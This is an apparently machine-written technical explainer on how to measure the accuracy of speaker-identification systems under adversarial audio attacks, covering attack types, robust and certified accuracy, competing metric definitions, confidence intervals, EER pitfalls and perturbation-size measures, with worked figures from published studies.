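# Measuring the accuracy of speaker identification under adversarial attack

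## Speaker identification and adversarial perturbations

Speaker identification automatically determines who is speaking in a recording. It is one branch of speaker recognition, which also includes checking whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Financial firms use speaker recognition to authenticate customers remotely, and smart homes use it to control access to devices, according to *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

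Speaker identification systems do well on ordinary speech but very badly on speech altered to cause errors. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tests three large speech networks, fitted with small classifiers, on VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrity speech. The networks named the right speaker for 87.6% to 94.3% of recordings. Adding a computed signal with at most a thousandth of the power of the speech reduced this to between 0.5% and 0.8%. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a drop from 94% to 0% for a network with 219,000 parameters. One of the three networks in the 2026 experiment has more than 300 million, so size alone has not protected these systems.

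### From a waveform to a name

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the sound pressure at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 of these samples per second. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes how audio files usually store each sample as an integer between -32,768 and 32,767, which software then divides by 32,768 to get a value between -1 and 1. Four seconds of speech therefore make a vector $x$ of 64,000 such values.

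Some networks take that vector directly, but many others take a *log-Mel spectrogram*, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. To compute one, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames (for example, 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10) and fades each frame out at its edges. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency in the frame, and a bank of triangular filters adds up the strengths of neighbouring frequencies. The filters follow the Mel scale, $f_{mel} = 2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$ with $f$ in hertz, so they are close together at low frequencies and far apart at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of each filter's output. With 80 filters, a common choice, the four-second recording becomes a table of about 400 frames by 80 values.

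The neural network proper has three parts in the typical design that Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, set out:

$$H = B(X), \qquad e = F(P(H)).$$

Here $X$ is the spectrogram, and the backbone $B$ turns it into a sequence $H$ of feature vectors, one per time step. The pooling stage $P$ reduces the sequence to a single vector, usually by taking the mean and standard deviation of each feature over time, so two-second and ten-second recordings yield vectors of the same length. A final projection $F$ gives the *speaker embedding* $e$, a vector that represents the voice. The best-known kind is the x-vector. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Speaker Embedding Models for Voice Privacy Protection* (Nakamura, Takahashi and Nakashika, 2025) tested x-vectors with 512 dimensions and embeddings with 192 dimensions from ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used successor.

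The system can reach a name from there in two ways. It can pass the embedding to a classifier that outputs one probability for each speaker in the training data, and pick the largest. Or it can compare embeddings. In that case each known speaker first *enrols* by supplying a few recordings, and the system averages their embeddings into a reference vector $c_k$ for speaker $k$. A new recording goes to the speaker with the nearest reference,

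$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_k \rho(f(x), c_k),$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the recording and $\rho$ is a distance, often one based on the angle between the two vectors. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, use this form with one, five or ten enrolment recordings per speaker. Its practical advantage is that an operator can add a customer without retraining anything.

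### Identification, open and closed, and verification

In *closed-set identification*, the system always chooses from a fixed list of known speakers, even when the voice belongs to a stranger. *Open-set identification* adds a threshold, and the system rejects the voice as unknown if the best match scores too low. For example, the speaker-tagging system in *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) splits audio into single-speaker segments and labels a segment "non-target" when no enrolled speaker matches well enough. In *verification*, the system decides only whether a voice matches one claimed identity.

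The same embedding network can serve closed-set identification, open-set identification and verification. Jati and colleagues point out that developers train most verification systems as classifiers over a fixed set of speakers, which is why they studied closed-set identification. But results on one task do not carry over to another. Accuracy in closed-set identification is the share of recordings given the right name. A verification system can trade false acceptances against false rejections by moving its threshold, so researchers usually report its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent. To cause an error in a closed-set system, an attacker must make another listed speaker score highest, whereas in an open-set system it may be enough to make the voice match nobody.

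### How a perturbation reaches the waveform

An *adversarial example* is a recording

$$x' = x + \delta$$

in which $\delta$, the perturbation, is small and the system gets $x'$ wrong. A *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits how large $\delta$ may be. In their main experiment Jati and colleagues let no sample change by more than 0.002 on the scale from -1 to 1, which is about 65 of the 32,768 integer steps on either side of zero.

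Random noise of that size would do little harm. The attacker needs to know which way to push each sample, and the training machinery of neural networks happens to supply exactly this. During training, software computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the probability of the right speaker falls, and then its gradient: how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight of the network. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. If $M$ is the log-Mel spectrogram of $x$, the chain rule gives

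$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_M L.$$

The factor $\nabla_M L$ comes from the network. The other factor is the derivative of the feature stage. It exists because fading and Fourier transforms are linear, the Mel filters take weighted sums, and the magnitude and the logarithm have derivatives everywhere except at zero. The feature stage doesn't need learnable parameters for this to work. Jati and colleagues built theirs as a fixed but differentiable block in front of the network, so they could compute perturbations of the sound itself. For the four-second recording, multiplying the two factors gives 64,000 numbers, one per sample, each indicating whether raising that sample makes an error more or less likely. Changing any one sample has little effect, but the changes add up because they all push the loss in the same direction.

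Against a system that compares embeddings, an attacker can use a loss that doesn't require a list of speakers. Nakamura and colleagues lowered the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered recordings by backpropagating through the encoder, the logarithm, the Mel filters and the Fourier transform.

Several earlier studies altered the spectrogram or similar features instead of the waveform. This is easier, but it assumes an attacker who can replace the system's intermediate data. Someone who uploads a file or plays a sound controls only the waveform, and because neighbouring frames overlap, an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any waveform. Accuracy measured this way is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

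The Mel stage discards much of the fine detail in a recording, which seems to help against crude distortion. Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness*, replaced every sample of a recording with its sign, +1 or -1, and tested two convolutional networks that differed only in their input. The EER rose from 1.1% to 17.1% for the Mel-based network and from 2.9% to 29.7% for the waveform-based one. But this distortion is the same whichever network is tested, while an attacker who has the network's gradient can tailor the changes to that network. To first order, the gradient has no component along changes that the Mel stage would discard, so it shows the attacker which changes will get through. The system that Jati and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy had a log-Mel front end.

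### What the attacker wants and knows

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong name, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the system gives the wrong name the attacker chose. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used untargeted attacks because they found them easier to carry out, and therefore presumably harder to defend against. Adversarial accuracy, the share of test recordings that still get the right name after a stated attack, usually refers to untargeted attacks. If a bank's system has 5% adversarial accuracy, it is unreliable, but the figure does not show how often an attacker could pass for a chosen customer.

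In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients exactly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks this access but may be able to submit recordings and see the outputs. A *transfer attack* is a black-box attack that needs no queries. The attacker computes perturbations on their own model, the *source*, and then tries them on the *target*. Some cases are mixed. For example, an attacker may know the recogniser but not the parameters of a defence placed in front of it, which Joshi and colleagues call grey-box. An attack is *adaptive* if its designer took the defence into account.

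Jati and colleagues assumed the attacker has white-box access so that their evaluation would not rely on any part of the model staying secret. Such access may look unrealistic, but that is a good reason to assume it when the aim is to find the worst case.

Most published figures come from four kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every sample by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A transfer attack can use any of these methods on the source model and then try the result on the target.

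### A worst case between two bounds

What an operator would really like to know is the *robust accuracy*: the share of recordings that the system gets right whatever perturbation an attacker adds within the budget. For $n$ test recordings $x_i$ with true speakers $y_i$, and with $g(x)$ for the name that the system gives and $\|\delta\|$ for the size of the perturbation,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : g(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

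Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a study of image classifiers, notes that the problem is computationally intractable in general. An attack tries only some perturbations. If it finds one that works, the recording is not robust, but if it finds none, the recording may be robust or the attack may have been too weak. Adversarial accuracy is therefore never lower than robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a lower and more informative figure.

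Mousavi and colleagues ran four attacks on a defended system that identified 83.6% of clean recordings correctly. Accuracy fell to 53.0%, 51.8%, 42.2% and 40.5% under the individual attacks, so anyone who had run only the mildest could have reported 53.0% in good faith. When the researchers counted a recording as correct only if the system identified it under all four attacks, accuracy was 37.7%. This was lower than under any single attack because different attacks caused errors on different recordings. They also checked that running the attacks for longer did not reduce accuracy further, which makes 37.7% more credible as an estimate. It is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack, since a fifth attack might lower it.

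A bound from the other side needs proof. *Certified accuracy* is the share of recordings that the system identifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no perturbation of the given size can change the answer. Such a proof may fail to cover a recording that is in fact robust, so certified accuracy can only understate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) states the relation for image classifiers, and it holds for any classifier:

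$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy}.$$

Suppose that, out of 100 recordings, the system misidentifies 60 under attack and a proof covers 25 of the others. Robust accuracy then lies between 25% and 40%, and a better attack or a better proof could settle the remaining 15 recordings. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas an adversarial accuracy of 40% already allows for failures, so no single new failure contradicts it.

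The inequality holds only if both figures concern the same system and the same set of perturbations, which is easy to get wrong in audio. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) examines randomized smoothing, a common method of proof that adds random noise. The guarantee applies to the space where the noise was added, so a proof about changes to a spectrogram gives no lower bound for attacks on the waveform. The proof also applies to a smoothed version of the network rather than the original. Korzh and colleagues certify a version that averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of the recording, so an upper bound is comparable with their lower bound only if it comes from attacks on that version.

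Operators of voice authentication want accuracy under attack to be high, and the danger for them is a measurement that overstates it. Other researchers want the accuracy to be low. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes the same perturbations both as a risk to recognition systems and as a way to protect speakers' privacy, since a person can publish an altered recording that software will fail to link to them. The worst case for that person is the most accurate recogniser that anyone might use, so a low accuracy measured on one model can overstate the protection. When Nakamura and colleagues computed perturbations against ECAPA-TDNN for 100 recordings, that model's accuracy fell to 14%, but TitaNet, another embedding network, still identified the right speaker 97% of the time.

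## The clean baseline and the figures computed from it

Any figure for the damage done by an attack depends on *clean accuracy*, the share of unmodified test recordings that the system assigns to the right speaker. An accuracy of 32% under attack is a large drop for a system with a clean accuracy of 100%, but a negligible one for a system with a clean accuracy of 33%. Researchers combine clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in several ways, and the results can differ by ten percentage points on the same test.

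### Six figures from one test

Suppose a test has $n$ recordings and the system names the right speaker for $a$ of them when they are clean. After the attack it is still right about $b$ of those $a$ recordings, and it is now also right about $c$ recordings that it got wrong before. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{a}{n}, \qquad \text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{b+c}{n},$$

$$\text{absolute drop} = \frac{a-b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a-b-c}{a}.$$

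The *attack success rate* for untargeted attacks has two common definitions. One is the share of all recordings that the system gets wrong after the attack, $(n-b-c)/n$. The other is the same share among only the recordings that the system identified correctly before the attack, $(a-b)/a$.

In an invented example, a system correctly identifies the speaker in 900 of 1,000 clean recordings. After an attack, it still gets 300 of those 900 right, and it also gets 20 of the 100 it originally got wrong.

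| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Adversarial accuracy | (300 + 20) / 1,000 | 32.0% |
| Absolute drop | 90.0 − 32.0 | 58.0 percentage points |
| Relative drop | 58.0 / 90.0 | 64.4% |
| Attack success rate, all recordings | 680 / 1,000 | 68.0% |
| Attack success rate, first identified correctly | 600 / 900 | 66.7% |

The measured effect of the same attack on the same system is 58%, 64.4%, 66.7% or 68%, depending on the formula. The 68% includes 80 recordings that the system already got wrong without the attack. By that definition, an attack that added no perturbation would have a success rate of 10%, compared with 0% by the other definition.

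The relative drop and the 66.7% differ by $c/a$, here 2.2 points, because the 20 corrected recordings raise adversarial accuracy but do not enter $(a-b)/a$. An attack can correct a recording when the attack software lacks the true name and pushes the recording away from whatever name the system gave, even if that name is wrong.

They also affect the upper bound on robust accuracy. Every budget allows a perturbation of zero, so a recording that the system gets wrong when clean cannot count as robust. This tightens the upper bound in the example from 32% to $b/n = 30\%$.

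This correction can be very large. Joshi and colleagues trained one network on recordings altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.1 and tested it with the same attack and budget. It identified 96.1% of the attacked recordings but only 46.4% of the clean ones, an absolute drop of −49.7 points. They attributed the low clean accuracy to overfitting to attacked speech. Someone who saw only the 96.1% would think the system nearly invulnerable, but it misidentifies more than half of the clean recordings.

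Even in less extreme cases, the formulas can rank two systems differently. Jati and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained partly on FGSM examples. FGSM reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 94% to 25% and the retrained network's from 82% to 20%. The retrained network has the smaller absolute drop (62 points against 69) but the larger relative drop (76% against 73%), and it is less accurate both with and without the attack. Its absolute drop is smaller because its accuracy was lower to begin with, so an absolute drop reported without the baseline is nearly useless for choosing between systems.

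Labels can also mislead. In *DiffAttack* (2025), a study of generated speech that imitates a chosen speaker, the "Acc" column contains the targeted attack success rate, so 73.4% there is a good result for the attacker, not the system. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports raising the success of targeted transfer attacks on four commercial services by between 20.9% and 70.7%. Those figures are gains over earlier attacks, so calculating the new success rates also requires the earlier ones.

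### What a high baseline can hide

Clean accuracy near 100% is easy to reach with few speakers and is a poor measure of how hard the task was. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 99.3% for both a network trained on 24 speakers and one trained on 6. Guessing would be right 4% of the time with 24 speakers and 17% with 6.

With equally many recordings per speaker, guessing gives an accuracy of 10% for 10 speakers, 2.5% for the 40 speakers of Joshi and colleagues, and 0.4% for the 251 of Jati and colleagues. Accuracy under attack can fall below these levels. A perturbation that merely erased the voice would still leave a ten-speaker system right about one time in ten, so an accuracy of 0% means that the attack is steering the system towards wrong names. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives a particular wrong name, and a random wrong name would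 match it in 11% of cases with 10 speakers but in only 0.4% with 251. A targeted success rate of 15% is therefore only slightly above chance with 10 speakers but far above it with 251.

Which speakers are enrolled also matters. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked a closed-set system with five enrolled speakers, three women and two men. Making the system mistake one speaker for another took an average of 92 steps when the two were of the same gender and 146 when they were not. A short list of very different voices may therefore make a system look more robust than it would be with thousands of customers, many of whom sound alike.

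A baseline of exactly 100% is convenient because, with no clean errors, the absolute and relative drops are equal, and so are the two success rates. But it no longer separates good systems from adequate ones. Four of the five networks that Joshi and colleagues tested had 100% clean accuracy on their 40 speakers, yet under one setting of BIM their accuracies ranged from 2.2% to 30.5%.

The clean baseline can vary even within a single paper. Jati and colleagues report clean accuracy for their small network as 94% in their main results, which average ten runs, and 98% in their transfer experiment, presumably because they retrained the network. The same FGSM attack reduces accuracy to 25% in the main results and 19% in the transfer experiment, which are absolute drops of 69 and 79 points. A calculation of the drop should use the clean accuracy of the model that was attacked, not the best figure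 from elsewhere in the paper.

Clean accuracy also depends on how the test speech is separated from the training speech. Jati and colleagues used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings divided into short utterances, and put 90% of each speaker's utterances into training and 10% into the test. Splitting by utterance can put neighbouring sentences from the same reading session in both sets. The network may then use the microphone and room as well as the voice to identify the speaker, in which case clean accuracy will overstate how well it would do on recordings from a later session. Holding out whole chapters or sessions would avoid this.

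*Who is Real Bob?* shows how much a change of channel can matter. One of its closed-set systems identified 99.3% of clean recordings from files, but only 85% when Chen and colleagues played normal voices through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone a metre away. The other system still got 100%. It is hard to say whether a shared session would bias *adversarial* accuracy up or down, because nobody knows in advance whether an attack more easily disturbs the cues from the voice or those from the room.

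### Which recordings enter the test

Some researchers attack only recordings whose clean versions the system identifies correctly. This saves computing time and makes the attack's success rate on those recordings the natural figure to report. But accuracy on those recordings starts at 100% because of how they were chosen, so researchers have to report clean accuracy on the full set alongside it.

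If only successful attacks are kept, the attacked network's accuracy on them is 0% whatever the strength of the attacks. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, built a collection of about 200,000 attacked recordings this way, adding a recording only if the network under attack misidentified the speaker. This suited their purpose, which was to train a second network to tell attack methods apart. The 96.3% accuracy they report is for naming the attack, not the speaker.

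A success rate is also hard to work out from such a collection. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, describe a dataset made the same way, with 34,000 successful training examples from one form of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For each attack they drew a random quarter of a larger collection. They identify that collection as the development set of VoxCeleb1, but *AdvEst* identifies it as the training part of VoxCeleb2, which is more than six times the size. The success rate would be about 91% if the quarter came from VoxCeleb1 and 14% if it came from VoxCeleb2.

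Experiments run in stages need the same care. Chen and colleagues made 100 altered recordings on a system of their own and sent them to Microsoft's Azure service, which identified 26 as the intended speaker. They then used a loudspeaker to play recordings that had worked, and report a success rate of 70%. If the recordings that failed as files would also have failed when played aloud, the success rate across all 100 is about 18%.

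Chen and colleagues' test of Azure's verification service is a more extreme example. The service refused to process 190 of 200 altered recordings, returning an error message about noise, and accepted one of the remaining ten. They report a success rate of 10%, which excludes the refusals. If an attacker cannot avoid these refusals, they should count as failed attempts, which makes the success rate 0.5%.

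### Sampling error

If a system is right about 32 of 100 attacked recordings, its accuracy on all similar recordings might well be 25% or 40%. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent recordings is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 32 out of 100 this gives 23.7% to 41.7%. For 320 out of 1,000 it gives 29.2% to 35.0%. The simpler formula $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives similar results in the middle of the range, but at 0% and 100% its width is zero, and those are exactly the values that attack experiments produce. By the Wilson formula, 0 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 3.7%.

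Tests with 100 items are common because attacks are slow to compute. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing robustness, gives the test size beside most of its results. In one of its video experiments, accuracy under attack was 51% without a defence and 44% with it, on 100 videos. With so few videos, this difference is not enough to conclude that the defence did harm.

Joshi and colleagues justified the size of their test set, 1,283 recordings, with Doddington's rule of 30, a rule of thumb from speaker recognition that an error rate should be based on at least 30 errors before anyone trusts it. A count of about 30 rare events has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$, or 18% of the count. Multiplying by 1.645 for 90% confidence gives 30%, so with 30 errors, one can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within about 30% of the observed one. Since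 30 out of 1,283 is 2.3%, they conclude that they can measure error rates down to 2.3%.

Their clean error rates, mostly 0%, are below that limit. The test can show that the rates are low (no errors in 1,283 recordings is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%) but cannot rank them. Under strong attacks, the same rule applies to correct answers, because they become the rare event. An accuracy of 1% or 2% under attack is close to zero, but calling a system that scores 2% "twice as robust" as one that scores 1% would rest on about a dozen recordings.

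All of this assumes that the recordings are independent, and they usually aren't. The 1,283 recordings come from 40 people, about 32 each, and some voices are easier to disguise than others. A common correction divides the number of recordings by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number per speaker and $r$ is the correlation between results for the same speaker. If $r$ were 0.1, the 1,283 recordings would give about as much information as 313 independent ones. Attacking each recording several times makes the problem worse. In *Who is Real Bob?* the 100 attacks on the closed-set system come from 25 recordings by five people, each aimed at the four other speakers in turn. If the attacks were independent, 99 successes out of 100 would give an interval from 94.6% to 99.8%, but five people are too few for such a precise estimate about speakers in general. Jati and colleagues criticised the experiment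 for this reason. One remedy is to compute the interval by resampling whole speakers instead of single recordings.

Comparing two systems is easier than these wide intervals suggest if both are tested on the same recordings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that system A gets 320 of 1,000 attacked recordings right and system B gets 350. If these are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −1.1 to 7.1 points, which includes zero. But suppose that both systems get the same 300 recordings right, A alone gets another 20, and B alone gets another 50. Only the 70 recordings on which the systems disagree help to rank them. McNemar's test treats these disagreements like tosses of a fair coin, which would split as unevenly as 50 to 20 less than once in a thousand times. The interval for the difference shrinks to between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

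The comparison is still paired even if the attacker computes a fresh perturbation for each system, because the original recordings are the same. It requires results for each recording, which published accuracy tables do not contain, though authors could release these results with very little effort.

### Systems that can reject a speaker

Everything so far assumes that the system always gives a name from its list. An open-set system compares its best score with a threshold $\theta$,

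$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k S_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k S_k(x) \ge \theta,\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $S_k(x)$ is the score of recording $x$ for enrolled speaker $k$. A verification system follows the same rule with one enrolled speaker. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of recordings by strangers that the system accepts. The *false rejection rate* is the share of recordings by enrolled speakers that it turns away. An open-set system can also accept an enrolled speaker under the wrong name.

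A single accuracy figure describes these errors poorly. If 80% of the test recordings come from strangers, a system that rejects everybody is 80% accurate. What counts as a successful attack also depends on the attacker's goal. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists five combinations of source and target for open-set identification, three for closed-set identification and two for verification. A stranger may want to pass for one particular customer, or for any customer. Someone else may want to lock out an enrolled speaker, which is a denial-of-service attack. *Who is Real Bob?* defines success in untargeted open-set attacks as not being rejected. That definition suits the stranger but not the lockout, where the attacker wants the enrolled speaker to be rejected.

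The equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, is a useful summary of clean performance because it does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is misleading under attack because a deployed system's threshold is already set, and the operator cannot retune it on recordings he does not know are adversarial.

Recomputing the EER on attacked recordings can understate the effect of an attack. Suppose strangers' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and enrolled speakers' scores with mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. At a threshold of 2, both error rates are 2.3%. If an attack raises every stranger's score by 2, the system accepts half of all strangers at that threshold. But a researcher who recomputes the EER on the attacked scores will get 15.9%, because the calculation moves the threshold to 3. Researchers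 should instead fix the threshold on clean recordings, preferably ones outside the test set, and report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

Chen and colleagues set the decision threshold in advance, aiming for a clean false acceptance rate near 10%. In newer work on verification, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) also uses a predefined threshold and counts a targeted attack as successful when the score exceeds it.

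### Verification under attack

Joshi and colleagues added a verification experiment to their 2021 identification study and reported EERs. They used about 37,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, each comparing an enrolment recording with a test recording of at most five seconds. The attacker knew the enrolment recording and altered only the test recording. This takes a lot of computation because the attacker needs a new perturbation for every pair, not just one per recording.

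The table gives EERs, in per cent, for the undefended system and two defended ones. The first defence passes the recording through a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from its spectrogram. The second adds random noise to the recording before the vocoder. The attacker could compute gradients through the vocoder as well.

| Attack | Budget ε | No defence | Vocoder | Noise and vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
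| None | – | 2.20 | 3.08 | 21.29 |
| FGSM | 0.0001 | 18.73 | 11.54 | 22.02 |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 37.96 | 31.46 | 23.08 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 38.22 | 36.07 | 26.68 |
| BIM | 0.0001 | 48.89 | 23.98 | 22.28 |
| BIM | 0.001 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 27.89 |
| BIM | 0.01 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 49.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | none | 50.00 | 41.97 | 21.23 |

BIM with a budget of 0.0001, or about three integer steps, raised the EER of the bare system from 2.2% to 48.9%, close to the 50% that random guessing would give. Joshi and colleagues calibrated the scores on clean trials, but this does not fix the threshold used for the EER, since rescaling all scores leaves their order unchanged. The 48.9% therefore already includes the benefit of choosing the threshold after the attack. Moving the threshold away from the point where the two error rates are equal always raises one of them, so whatever threshold an operator uses, including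 one set on clean trials, at least one error rate is 48.9% or more. The EER does not show which one, and the difference matters greatly to a bank.

The repeated EER of 50.00% looks like a ceiling set by the method of calculation. If so, the identical values don't show that the attacks are equally strong. An attack that made strangers score higher than genuine speakers could make the two error rates cross well above 50%, but some standard ways of computing the EER cap it at 50% because an operator could do that well by accepting at random.

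The last column shows again why the baseline matters. The system with noise and vocoder has a clean EER almost ten times that of the undefended system. BIM at 0.0001 raises it by only one point, so a table listing only changes in EER would make the defence look excellent. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the defended system performs worse than the undefended one.

In the separate identification test with 40 speakers, the undefended network still named 83.4% of recordings correctly under BIM at the same budget of 0.0001. Joshi and colleagues call speaker verification "very vulnerable", but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether it is inherently easier to attack than identification. One uses audiobook readings and the other celebrity speech from the internet. For identification, Joshi and colleagues retrained the last layers on the same 40 people who appear in the test, whereas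 the verification system compares embeddings. Since clean accuracy was 100% on only 40 voices, many recordings may have been hard to confuse with another speaker. In a verification trial, the attacker only has to move the score across a single threshold and can tailor the perturbation to the pair of recordings.

The scales also differ, since guessing gives a 50% error rate in verification and 97.5% in identification among 40 speakers. Measuring how much the task itself contributes would require running both tasks on the same speakers and recordings with the same embedding network. A perturbation budget that looks nearly harmless in a small closed-set test can severely degrade a closely related network in another setting, so the 83.4% figure is not evidence that perturbations of this size are safe to ignore.

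### Open-set results

*Who is Real Bob?* describes FakeBob, an attack on open-set speaker identification that doesn't need access to the system's gradients. It estimates them from the scores the system gives to many slightly different recordings, and it estimates the unknown threshold in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tested two older statistical systems with five enrolled speakers. On clean recordings, the systems accepted 7.9% and 11.2% of strangers and rejected 1.0% and 4.2% of enrolled speakers. With a perturbation budget of 0.002, strangers passed for the chosen speaker in 99% of attacks on both systems. A clean false acceptance rate around 10% is lax, and a stricter threshold would have made the attack harder, though Chen and colleagues got similar results with the threshold set at the equal error rate (EER).

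The clean baseline for the Azure results is weaker than it seems. The open-set service had a clean false acceptance rate of 0%, but the test used only 20 recordings by four strangers, so the true rate could be as high as 16%. In the attack, the service accepted 26 of 100 altered recordings as the intended speaker and 41 as some enrolled speaker. Chen and colleagues had chosen source recordings that the service rejected when clean, so the perturbation caused every acceptance.

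Their experiments in a room show why an attack's success rate should be reported with the false rejection rate. With white noise at 75 decibels in the background, FakeBob succeeded in only 2% of attempts, but the system also rejected 97% of normal recordings by its own enrolled speakers, so the low success rate is hardly evidence of robustness. At 60 decibels, the attack succeeded 57% of the time and the false rejection rate was 30%.

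More recent results come mainly from verification. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the acceptance threshold in advance, at either the EER or the minimum of a detection cost, which is a weighted sum of false acceptances and false rejections. Their attack was accepted as the enrolled speaker in up to 91.65% of cases with only 50 queries, while they report that FakeBob needs at least 10,000. But the attack generates new speech instead of adding a small perturbation to an existing recording, so it has no budget ε. Its success rate therefore belongs with figures for impersonation, and subtracting it from 100% does not give an adversarial accuracy. Hwang and colleagues also do not cover identification. A modern neural system that must both choose among many enrolled speakers and reject strangers needs a large test with a threshold fixed on clean speech, and the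 five-speaker experiments of 2019 are a poor substitute for one.

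## How the size of a perturbation is measured in audio

Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the perturbation. Audio researchers mostly report four measures of size. Two are norms, computed from the perturbation alone. The third, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares the perturbation with the speech, and the fourth, PESQ, is a quality score based on a model of human hearing.

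### Norms on the waveform

For a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ samples, the L-infinity and L2 norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one sample, and the budget ε usually limits this norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples, so its square is the total energy of the perturbation.

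A single click of height 0.002 has the same L-infinity norm as a hiss that changes all 64,000 samples of a four-second recording by 0.002, but their L2 norms are 0.002 and 0.51. The L2 norm also grows with the length of the recording. The same hiss lasting 16 seconds has an L2 norm of 1.01, although it is no louder. An L2 budget of 0.5 therefore allows a steady hiss of about 0.002 in a four-second clip but only 0.001 in a 16-second one. In either clip, it also allows one click at half of full scale, which anybody would hear. Dividing the L2 norm by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, gives the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude and removes the dependence on length.

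### From a budget to decibels

The most common budget in speaker identification is ε = 0.002, or 65.5 steps of 16-bit audio. That is $20\log_{10} 0.002 = -54$ decibels (dB) relative to full scale.

How this compares with the speech depends on the recording. If $P_x$ and $P_\delta$ are the mean squared samples of the speech and the perturbation, then

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{rms}(x)}{\text{rms}(\delta)}.$$

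A higher SNR means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. Mousavi and colleagues limit the perturbation to a thousandth of the power of the speech, which is an SNR of 30 dB. A perturbation within an L-infinity budget of ε has an RMS amplitude of at most ε, so its SNR is at least $20\log_{10}(\text{rms}(x)/\varepsilon)$. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.06, a budget of 0.002 gives a minimum SNR of $20\log_{10} 30 = 29.5$ dB. The SNR of an FGSM perturbation is almost exactly this minimum because FGSM changes practically every sample by the full ε.

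| Budget ε | 16-bit steps | Level re full scale | Lowest SNR, speech at RMS 0.06 | Lowest SNR, speech at RMS 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | −80 dB | 55.6 dB | 35.6 dB |
| 0.0005 | 16.4 | −66 dB | 41.6 dB | 21.6 dB |
| 0.001 | 32.8 | −60 dB | 35.6 dB | 15.6 dB |
| 0.002 | 65.5 | −54 dB | 29.5 dB | 9.5 dB |
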